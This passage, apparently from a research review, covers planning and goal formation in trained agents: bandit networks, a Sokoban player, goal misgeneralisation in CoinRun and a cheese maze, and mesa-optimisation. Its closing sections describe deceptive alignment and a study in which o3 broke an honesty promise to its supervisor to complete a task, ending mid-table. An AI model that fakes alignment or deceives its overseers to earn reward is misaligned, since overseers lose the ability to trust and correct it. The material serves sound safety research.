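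A sceptic can therefore object that the network is only running a rule installed by training, even when it appears to change strategy. Some direct evidence from the two-step task supports this objection. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained their own networks and compared their choices, trial by trial, with those of candidate algorithms. The networks' choices matched those of the agent that estimates which state is good and responds to it, but not those of the planner, and the match became closer with more training.

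The objection is correct in that a frozen network is a fixed function from histories to actions, so it always applies the same rule. But Bayes' rule is fixed too, and an agent that followed it exactly would still be inferring its task. The important difference is between a rule that goes straight from the last result to an action and one that first estimates the situation from many results. Ji-An and Mattar's networks did the latter. In the earlier example, the number of failures needed to change the choice depends on how many rewards came before and on how often the arms swap. A rule that only counts failures would ignore both, whereas Wang and colleagues' networks adapted to volatility within an episode.

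A rule that pairs particular stimuli with particular responses would also fail on new stimuli. Wang and colleagues tested this with a task that the psychologist Harry Harlow devised for monkeys. The network saw two pictures, had to learn which one brought reward, and got a new pair after six trials. The test pictures never appeared in training. On the first trial of each pair the network could only guess, but from the second it chose correctly almost every time, even when its guess had been wrong. Only 28% of the 50 networks trained reached that level.

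Animals may learn in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites a study of reversal learning in which improvement across sessions depended on changing connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while learning within a session depended on that region's ongoing activity. If so, an animal may switch within a session without any change in its connections there, and the network's frozen weights are not a good reason to dismiss its switching.

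The sceptic has a stronger case about the range of tasks the rule covers. Wang and colleagues' networks did worse on independent arms if they had trained on arms whose payouts were linked, because they kept relying on a link that was no longer there. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents, which this training tends to produce, act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, and do not become more cautious. The network can infer which familiar kind of task it faces, but it has no evident way of noticing when the task is of an unfamiliar kind.

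A version of the two-step task can test whether such a network also predicts where its actions lead. In this version, described in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the usual and rare transitions sometimes swap. A reward in B is then not enough to determine the next action, so a fixed response to "B is good" fails, while a planner can still succeed. The Sokoban-playing network gives stronger evidence of planning.

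The estimate of which arm or state is good fits the definition of an internally inferred goal, although most of the evidence that it drives behaviour is correlational. Wang and colleagues came closest to intervening on it, using a network that received prediction errors as input instead of rewards. When they lowered this signal after a risky option paid off, the network, whose weights were frozen, chose that option less often, as rats did when experimenters blocked the corresponding dopamine signal. This manipulation changed the network's input rather than the estimate itself.

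These networks select among possible tasks and change strategy after failure, but they depend on information about reward at nearly every step. They therefore offer little evidence on the third part of minimal autonomy, which is continuing to act without that information.

### Foraging among predators

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) put recurrent networks in a simulated world where an agent may go a long time between meals. The world is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window of it. Cows provide food, but eating them depletes the local supply, so the agent has to leave a patch and come back later. Lakes provide unlimited water, and predators chase the agent when they see it. The agent also has to sleep, and it can't move while asleep. The layout is new in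 every episode.

The network does not receive its reward as an input, but it observes the levels from which the reward is calculated:

R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

The sign is +1 for a level above 5, −1 for one below it and 0 at exactly 5. An agent with all four levels above 5 receives a reward of 0.5 per step, and each level that drops below 5 lowers that reward by 0.2. The formula has no term for exploring, remembering where the cows were or avoiding predators.

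The agents trained for three billion steps. Early on they stayed near their starting point, a strategy the researchers call "fishing". After about 20,000 rounds of updates, they fairly suddenly began to travel further, make more tools and balance food against water. Simmons-Edler and colleagues then froze the weights and observed the agents in arenas they had not seen.

A trained agent began by walking in widening loops around its starting point, much as ants do when they search for a displaced nest. Once it had found some patches, it returned to them by direct routes, while still exploring on the way. It ate about once every 95 steps. Agents without recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died sooner. The agents mainly avoided predators, and those that could not injure predators survived about as long as those that could.

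To find out what guided the return trips, the researchers looked at where an agent had been heading 50 steps before it ate. They fitted a regression to 7,978 such choices by five agents. The strongest predictors of which patch an agent chose were a recent visit and a large number of cows seen there. Agents also tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators or had already eaten more, but these effects were much weaker. So an agent weighed several remembered features at once, but the regression left most of the variation in choices unexplained (pseudo-R² = 0.12).

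The researchers also recorded the activity of the network's 512 recurrent units and trained probes to decode the agent's position from it. They trained the probes on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter. The probes predicted the agent's past and future positions, up to 50 to 100 steps away, better than a baseline of average movement. They could decode position relative to the starting point but not relative to the agent's own body. This fits the agents' behaviour, since they often returned to where they had started.

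Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as evidence of planning without an explicit model of the world. The neural evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence. The researchers also trained these networks to report their own position. Without that training, the probes fell to chance, although the agents moved in much the same way and did worse only in large arenas. The position code was therefore partly a result of the added task. Decoding a future position also does not show that the agent has chosen a destination, because the future position of anything that moves in a regular way is partly predictable. The researchers did not test whether altering the activity would make the agent go somewhere else.

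These agents still did more than the bandit networks. They switched between searching, feeding, drinking, sleeping and escaping as their internal levels and surroundings changed, and they walked dozens of steps towards food they could not see. They had a kind of feedback throughout, because they could observe their hunger.

### Rewards in a language model's prompt

A language model also works with frozen weights. Its context, the text it is given, can serve the same purpose as recurrent activity in Wang and colleagues' networks, since it records what the model has tried and how that turned out. Researchers call this kind of learning in-context reinforcement learning, a term that *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) traces to Laskin and colleagues, who in 2022 trained a network on records from many tasks to predict the best action. General-purpose language models are a harder case because nobody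 trained them specifically for bandits.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, had language models attempt a task repeatedly. After each attempt, the model received a numerical reward, and the next prompt contained all earlier attempts with their rewards. The answers improved as this record grew, even when the model scored its own attempts.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model, all since superseded, on two-armed bandits. The prompt described two planets that might have gold and listed the results of every earlier visit. Each model played 200 games of 100 trials in each condition. When one planet had gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the models' answers were set to have almost no randomness, the models chose the better planet on 95% to 98% of trials. They switched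 planets after only 1% to 10% of the visits where they found no gold.

Wang, Ward and Zhang call this rigid, but if the planets never change, a learner that has seen one of them give a reward most of the time is right to ignore a single failure, just as a few failures should not overturn the million-to-one odds in the earlier example. Their other condition, in which both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, is more revealing. In 90% to 97% of games, the models chose the same planet in at least four fifths of the trials, while people split their visits about evenly. Staying with one planet did not reduce the models' rewards, because the planets were equally good, but the models had hardly checked whether they were. Adding randomness did not improve exploration. At the highest setting, Gemini-2.5 changed planet after half of its failures and found the better planet only 65% of the time.

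The planets never swapped, so this experiment could not show whether the models would notice a reversal. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* tested that in 2025 with Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, including reversal tasks. The study switched which option was better once, at trial 50. In some runs, Centaur never shifted away from the option that was no longer better.

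In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, a player has to discover a sorting rule from feedback, and the rule then changes without notice. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), a language model did well overall, but in every version of the test most of its errors were perseverative, meaning it kept using a rule that no longer worked. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the player learns of a change only by getting a card wrong.

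## A Sokoban player that forms plans nobody programmed

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and tries to push every box onto a target square. A bandit player can try again after a bad pull, but one bad move in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box in the mouth of a corridor can block the player from everything behind it. Because learning from a failed attempt often comes too late, the player has to reject a bad route before taking it.

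Sokoban on boards of unlimited size is also PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists do not expect any fast method to solve every level. Researchers mostly use small levels with four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 area to move in. The median solution in one standard set of these levels still takes 30 moves.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. They gave it neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching through moves. The reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target and −1 for each box pushed off one, with a small penalty for every step. The network received the board as input, but not the reward.

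Their network, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory shaped like the board. The version examined in later studies has three layers, each with 32 grids of numbers, called channels, that hold one number per square. The network updates each square by applying a small block of weights, called a kernel, to the three-by-three patch around it, and it uses the same kernel everywhere on the board. The three layers run three times before each move, for nine updates in a row, and the memory carries over to the next move.

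After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of unseen test levels. Another network, with planning built into its design, solved 84%. When levels had seven boxes instead of four, DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5%.

### Time to think

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to generalise to new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time. To test the effect of time, they made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid-shaped memory, did not improve with the extra steps.

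The board doesn't change while the agent stands still, so the improvement must come from further computation on the same picture. A planner would be expected to improve this way, but this is only indirect evidence of planning, because a network that slowly refined a set of rules of thumb might also improve with time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and noticed that it sometimes walked in a loop, returning to the same square without touching a box. The loops gave it more time to compute, although they looked wasteful because each step reduced its reward by 0.1.

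Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, when a hasty push does the most damage. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of these early loops disappeared. In another test, they made the agent wait whenever it was about to start a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, its next 30 steps were the same as they would have been after the loop, so the walking itself made no difference in those cases.

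Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for standing still shrank, the networks stood still more and walked in loops less, while the total time they spent on both stayed roughly constant. The researchers concluded that training had rewarded stalling because it prevented mistakes. On levels that the network could solve only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without that time.

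Some loops are probably accidents, though. Once a level has become unsolvable, the network also walks in circles until time runs out, and these loops have nothing to do with thinking.

### Three conditions for planning

To find out what the network does with the time, researchers had to look inside it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) first defined planning as forming plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence the agent's actions. Earlier definitions required an explicit model of the environment, which would have excluded DRC.

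The researchers guessed that a planner with a board-shaped memory would store its plan square by square. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. The answers depend on what the agent does later, so nobody can read them off the board.

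The researchers then trained probes to predict these answers from the network's memory. The smallest probe used the 32 numbers for a single square in one layer and had 160 weights, 32 for each answer. Because a simple probe might learn to predict sensible moves without any help from the network, they also trained probes on the picture of the board for comparison. The probes that used the memory did far better. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely helped them, so the network keeps the information about a square in the numbers for that square.

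The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They often contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but the network corrected most of these within a few moves.

### How the plans grow and change

Bush and colleagues watched a plan develop by applying the probes after every internal update. Arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, with several routes growing at once. Computer scientists call this two-ended search bidirectional search. It suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are visible from the start.

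A plan takes fewer updates to complete if it grows from both ends. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 7, so the box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6. If the plan starts with an arrow on square 1 and grows forward by one square per update, it needs five updates to reach square 6. If it also starts with an arrow on square 6 and grows backward, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 have arrows after one update, and all six have them after two.

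The network also revised plans that would not have worked. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor by the shortest route. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have got past it to push it the rest of the way. Within a few updates, the arrows moved to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the network first assigned two boxes to the same target, although one of them could reach only that target. It then reassigned the other box.

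Bush and colleagues also altered boards during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network formed another. It adapted less reliably when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, and in two of the five examples they present, the plan did not change. The network even planned routes from boxes to targets on boards without the agent, though on some of these it later lost the plan.

These are selected examples on levels that the researchers designed, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it. Bush and colleagues also ran a quantitative test on levels in which a box, a target and the agent stood at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearby box straight onto the nearby target earned an immediate reward but sealed the corridor. If the network plans backward from the far end, it should need more time to extend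 the plan to the entrance when the corridor is longer, and it did. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time for corridors of length 2, two steps of waiting for length 10, and three for length 14.

### Steering the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To show that the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. Each probe learns a list of 32 weights, w, for each of its five answers. Adding that list to the network's memory at a square makes the square look more like one with that answer:

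new memory at the square = old memory at the square + w

The researchers used two kinds of level, each offering a short route and a long one. In one kind, the agent had to walk to a distant part of the board, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" on squares along the short route and a direction on the one square where the long route began. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route.

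Each kind had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the procedure with random lists of numbers of about the same overall size. The table gives success rates averaged over five probes or five random replacements.

| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
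| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets of random numbers. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to push the agent off it. The evidence is therefore weakest for box paths in the first layer, where the trained probe beat the random numbers by only 25 percentage points, and much stronger in the third layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues showed, the network also filled in the rest of the long route by itself, so the change had altered its plan as well as its next move.

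Steering was harder on ordinary levels. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried it with a more precise method at 24,000 points in difficult puzzles. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the actual push in 49% of cases on average, but changing the planned direction of the agent worked in only 7%. The network often did not make pushes that would have ruined the puzzle. When the researchers counted a case as successful if any safe alternative direction worked, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

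Bush and colleagues also tracked when the plans appeared by saving the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each saved copy, they measured how well the probes worked and how many more levels out of 1,000 it solved when it had five steps to wait. The two measures rose together, and waiting helped reliably only once the plans were fairly well formed. This is weak evidence by itself, because many abilities improve during training. But it fits with their finding that, during the waiting steps, the plans became better predictions of what the agent would do.

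### Reading the plan from the weights

Probes show where a network stores a plan but not how it makes one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of one trained network by hand. They found that 59 channels, which they call path channels, held parts of the plan that they could read without a probe. For example, a high number on a square of a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

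Some path channels cover about the next ten moves and others cover moves further ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term channel once the earlier push is over.

To check these labels, the researchers erased the path channels' memory from one step to the next, which lowered the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing that of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Changing the box channels altered the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 53.2% for the channels that held the agent's own path. The researchers say the second figure is lower because these channels matter only when the agent is walking without pushing a box, and they had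 not separated those moments from the rest. This probably also explains why the agent-path probes did much worse in the difficult puzzles than in Bush and colleagues' levels, where the task was to walk.

The kernels extend plans one square at a time. One set of weights copies a number in the "box right" channel to the next square on the right, where the box would be after the push. Another copies it to the left, for plans that grow backward from a target. Weaker kernels pass a plan from one direction to another, so routes turn mainly when they can't continue straight. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as part of a learned transition model, a model of how actions change positions.

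The same kernels remove bad routes. Walls put negative numbers into the path channels. When a growing route hits a wall, the negative number spreads back along the route and weakens it until another route can take over. In one level, the researchers changed the negative numbers at a wall to positive ones, and the network kept the failed route and drew its plan straight through the wall. They repeated this change in 512 levels when the network was about to drop part of a plan. The network kept that part in 85% of cases for the long-term channels and 49% for the short-term ones.

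If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the square where the routes divide, and only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing channels, both routes stayed active. They found path channels, extension kernels and this kind of competition in four other networks they had trained from different random starting points.

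These findings bear on a disagreement about whether the network searches. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined "search" as generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the one with the highest value. They reported with low confidence that the network did not do this, because they had found no sign that it held several plans at once or stored a value for each. The later study found both routes in memory at the same time, and a mechanism that chose between them. The strength of a route also works somewhat like a value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But the network still differs from a conventional search program, which works out an expected result for each complete option.

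### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

The extension kernels contain part of a model of Sokoban, although nothing in the training algorithm required one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that agents of a certain kind must have such knowledge.

The term "world model" is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that even a policy can count as containing a model. Richens and colleagues define a world model narrowly, as an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

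They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. They assume nothing else about the agent, including how it was trained.

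The theorem says that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate of P, with an error no larger than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways, either by having the door open at most r times in 100 tries or by having it open more than r times. The robot must commit to one. A competent robot will choose "more than r" if r is 50 and "at most r" if r is 90. An optimal robot switches when r reaches 70, which reveals the probability. A less competent robot may switch a little earlier or later, which makes the estimate less exact.

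For P = 0.7, the error is at most about 0.065 if the agent matches the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 sub-goals. If the agent is only half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, this limit rises to about 0.09. If it matches the best possible agent on goals of up to 10,001 sub-goals, the limit falls to 0.0065. So even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model for long tasks.

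Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the model derived from their choices still had a low average error.

The theorem proves that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. The information can also have gaps, because an agent with limited skill need not know about very rare events. Richens and colleagues separately proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a world model at all. They constructed an agent that always makes the best choice for the next step but whose choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

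Their proof does not cover agents that see only part of their surroundings. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses that case.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban player. A box in a corner can never come out, so the player can't get from every state to every other. The network also doesn't receive different goals as input. Its kernels are evidence that it has a partial model, and the experiments that changed its plans are evidence that it uses that model.

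### A plan is not yet a choice of goal

Bush and colleagues chose in advance what their probes would look for, so the probes would have missed any other way the network planned. The later study of all 96 channels reduces this worry, but 21 channels remain unexplained. Some of the network's behaviour is also unexplained. It sometimes leaves one box halfway, moves another and then returns to the first, and nobody yet knows what triggers the switch. Moving the agent's starting position by a single square can also lead to a different and worse plan.

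Sokoban suits this network unusually well because each push affects only nearby squares, small kernels can represent such local changes, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of plans in a network with a different design, and preliminary evidence in a simplified version of Pac-Man. It is still unknown whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a less tidy environment.

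The network's ability to change strategy is the clearest of the three capacities in the working definition of minimal autonomy. The bandit networks changed strategy after a poor result, whereas this network can drop a route before taking a step along it. It also works without receiving reward as an input, which the bandit networks could not do, although it can still track its progress by seeing which boxes are on targets.

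The case that the network selects among goals is weaker. It assigns boxes to targets and changes these assignments when they conflict. But all the assignments are steps towards the same end, getting boxes onto targets, which training fixed in the weights. No experiment here gave the network an incentive to pursue a different end.

Even so, the network ranks routes by a standard slightly different from the reward. Each step reduces the reward, so a shorter route is worth more. To test whether the network also favours shorter routes, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes for one box in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was two squares short of completion, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The choice depended on how soon and how strongly a route connected,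 and length had no effect of its own. The researchers therefore call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself optimises for something. In ordinary levels, a short route usually connects first, so the difference rarely affects what the agent does.

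## Agents that learn a different goal from the one rewarded

The Sokoban network's departure from its reward has little practical effect. Other agents have learned goals that matched their reward throughout training but diverged considerably from it once their surroundings changed. This is called goal misgeneralisation: the agent stays competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent scores badly because it pursues something other than what was rewarded, even though the reward may be exactly right. This differs from the problem of a badly chosen reward, where an agent can score well while behaving badly.

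### Why reward does not settle the goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of an agent that trains in mazes where every door happens to be red. Two reward functions fit this training equally well:

R_door = 1 if the agent reaches a door, otherwise 0

R_red = 1 if the agent reaches something red, otherwise 0

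The designers wrote R_door, but both functions always give the same number in these mazes. The training algorithm works from that number, so it would adjust the network in the same way under either function.

Something other than reward must therefore decide between the two. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a simplified agent that switches between several fixed policies. It follows policy i for a share wᵢ of the time, and that policy earns an average reward rᵢ. The agent as a whole earns R̄, the average of these rewards weighted by the shares. Each share depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ, and a higher score means a larger share. If training changes the scores in whatever direction most increases R̄, each score changes at the rate

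dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄)

An agent comes to follow a policy more often if that policy earns more than the average. The rate of increase also depends on wᵢ, so if two such policies earn the same reward, the one the agent already follows more often gains faster. Suppose an agent starts with the following three policies and an average reward of 7, in a game where the coin is always at the right-hand end (the numbers are only for illustration).

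| Policy | Starting share | Reward | Rate of change of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head right | 50% | 10 | +1.5 |
| Head for the coin | 20% | 10 | +0.6 |
| Wander | 30% | 0 | −2.1 |

As training eliminates the wandering, the policy of heading right extends its lead over the policy of heading for the coin, although both earn the same reward. A real network learns some features more easily than others, though it does not consist of fixed policies. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

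### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents perform on new levels. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin brings a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on many of them and has to learn to play instead of memorising a sequence of moves.

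Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ordinary levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

Counting collected coins understates this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. This small advantage could come just from surviving longer. The agent did not seek out the coin and kept running past it.

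When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. Designers can add such levels by hand only if they know which features to separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that automatic methods for choosing training levels also reduce the problem, since they can favour levels in which the intended goal and its substitute lead to different results.

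Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had instead learned to head for the wall at the end of each level or just to head right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Their training method also gave each agent a "critic", a part that predicts future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. So the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

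This makes CoinRun a weaker example of an internally inferred goal than its fame suggests. An agent that runs on through the wall is not aiming for any particular place, and these experiments did not look for a representation of a destination in the network. Heading right may be closer to a habit than a goal in that sense. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" more broadly, for goal-directed behaviour in general and not only for a state to reach.

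The agent's behavior in another of their games is harder to explain as a habit of moving one way. The agent collected keys to open chests, and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys, which had been only a means of getting the reward.

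### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it was always in or near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the agents often went to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). It had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five block of squares.

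The researchers collected about 5,000 new mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separated at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances helped predict whether it did: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the point of separation to the cheese, and the walking distance between those same two points. A statistical model using them was right 82% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the walking distance. It would not affect an agent that only compared the lengths of routes, so seeing the cheese close by seems to make the network more likely to go there.

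About halfway through the network are 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers found that high numbers in eleven of these grids marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the eleven grids with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the point of separation changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

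The researchers then set one of the 32,768 numbers to 5.5, at a position they chose. The network often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well the further the target lay from the usual path to the top right corner. Editing all eleven grids worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

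Mini and colleagues used another intervention to separate the two goals. They subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector":

new activity = old activity + α × (activity with cheese − activity without cheese)

Setting α to −1 made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but setting it to +1 had little effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to do so. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

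The researchers concluded that the network had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued. The network's choices alone would also fit a single preference that weighs the cheese against the corner by distance. The interventions are better evidence for separate goals, because the researchers could change the pull of one destination without cancelling a change to the pull of the other. But a vector that works in only one direction does not simply control a goal's strength. The researchers also located the cheese in the network's activity much more precisely than they did the corner.

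This network comes closer to selecting among goals than the Sokoban player, whose plans all served the same end. But it has no memory from one step to the next, so only the current picture of the maze affects its choice. It has no internal need, like the rats' need for salt, that could change which goal it pursues.

### One learned objective or many tendencies

Before these experiments began, researchers already had a theory of how a trained system might acquire an aim of its own. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Reinforcement learning is an optimiser, since it searches for network weights that earn high reward. If the network it finds also runs such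 a search, they call that network a mesa-optimiser.

A mesa-optimiser has its own objective, the mesa-objective, which nobody wrote. Training selects this objective only because it leads to good results on the training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who pursue other goals and can decide not to have children. They were especially concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system understands its training objective and satisfies it only as a means to some other end.

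The theory is about what happens inside a system, so seeing an agent head for the wrong place does not confirm it. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The Sokoban network is better evidence, though researchers did not find an explicit objective in it that scores complete plans.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) questioned the separate assumption that a sufficiently capable agent will come to seek reward itself. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened any thoughts about the button.

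Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Like Hubinger and colleagues, Turner points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

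CoinRun and the cheese maze fit this account well. The policies learned things that had accompanied reward, and the maze network had several tendencies that depended on the situation instead of one overall objective. But these small networks had no evident way of thinking about reward, so they can't show what an agent that understands reward would do. Some reinforcement learning algorithms are also guaranteed to find the policy with the highest reward if the agent explores enough. Turner answers that real agents never explore that thoroughly. Others disagree. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* refers to the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner later specified that his essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the one used for CoinRun.

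On both views, the reward does not automatically become the agent's goal. They differ mainly on what the agent learns instead. Mesa-optimisation means a search guided by a single learned objective, while Turner expects a collection of learned tendencies. Turner noted that he had not yet worked out what would change if training started from a language model.

### Goals that form while language models train

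Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests, so it may already produce some reasoning about how to please a grader. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen that reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens. In the paper, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

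A model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so ordinary behaviour can't show which goal a model has. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite claims about what the grader rewarded. They then compared how the copies behaved. The logic resembles that of outcome devaluation in rats.

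In one test, a model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded task completion and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. Others had learned the reverse. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

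| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
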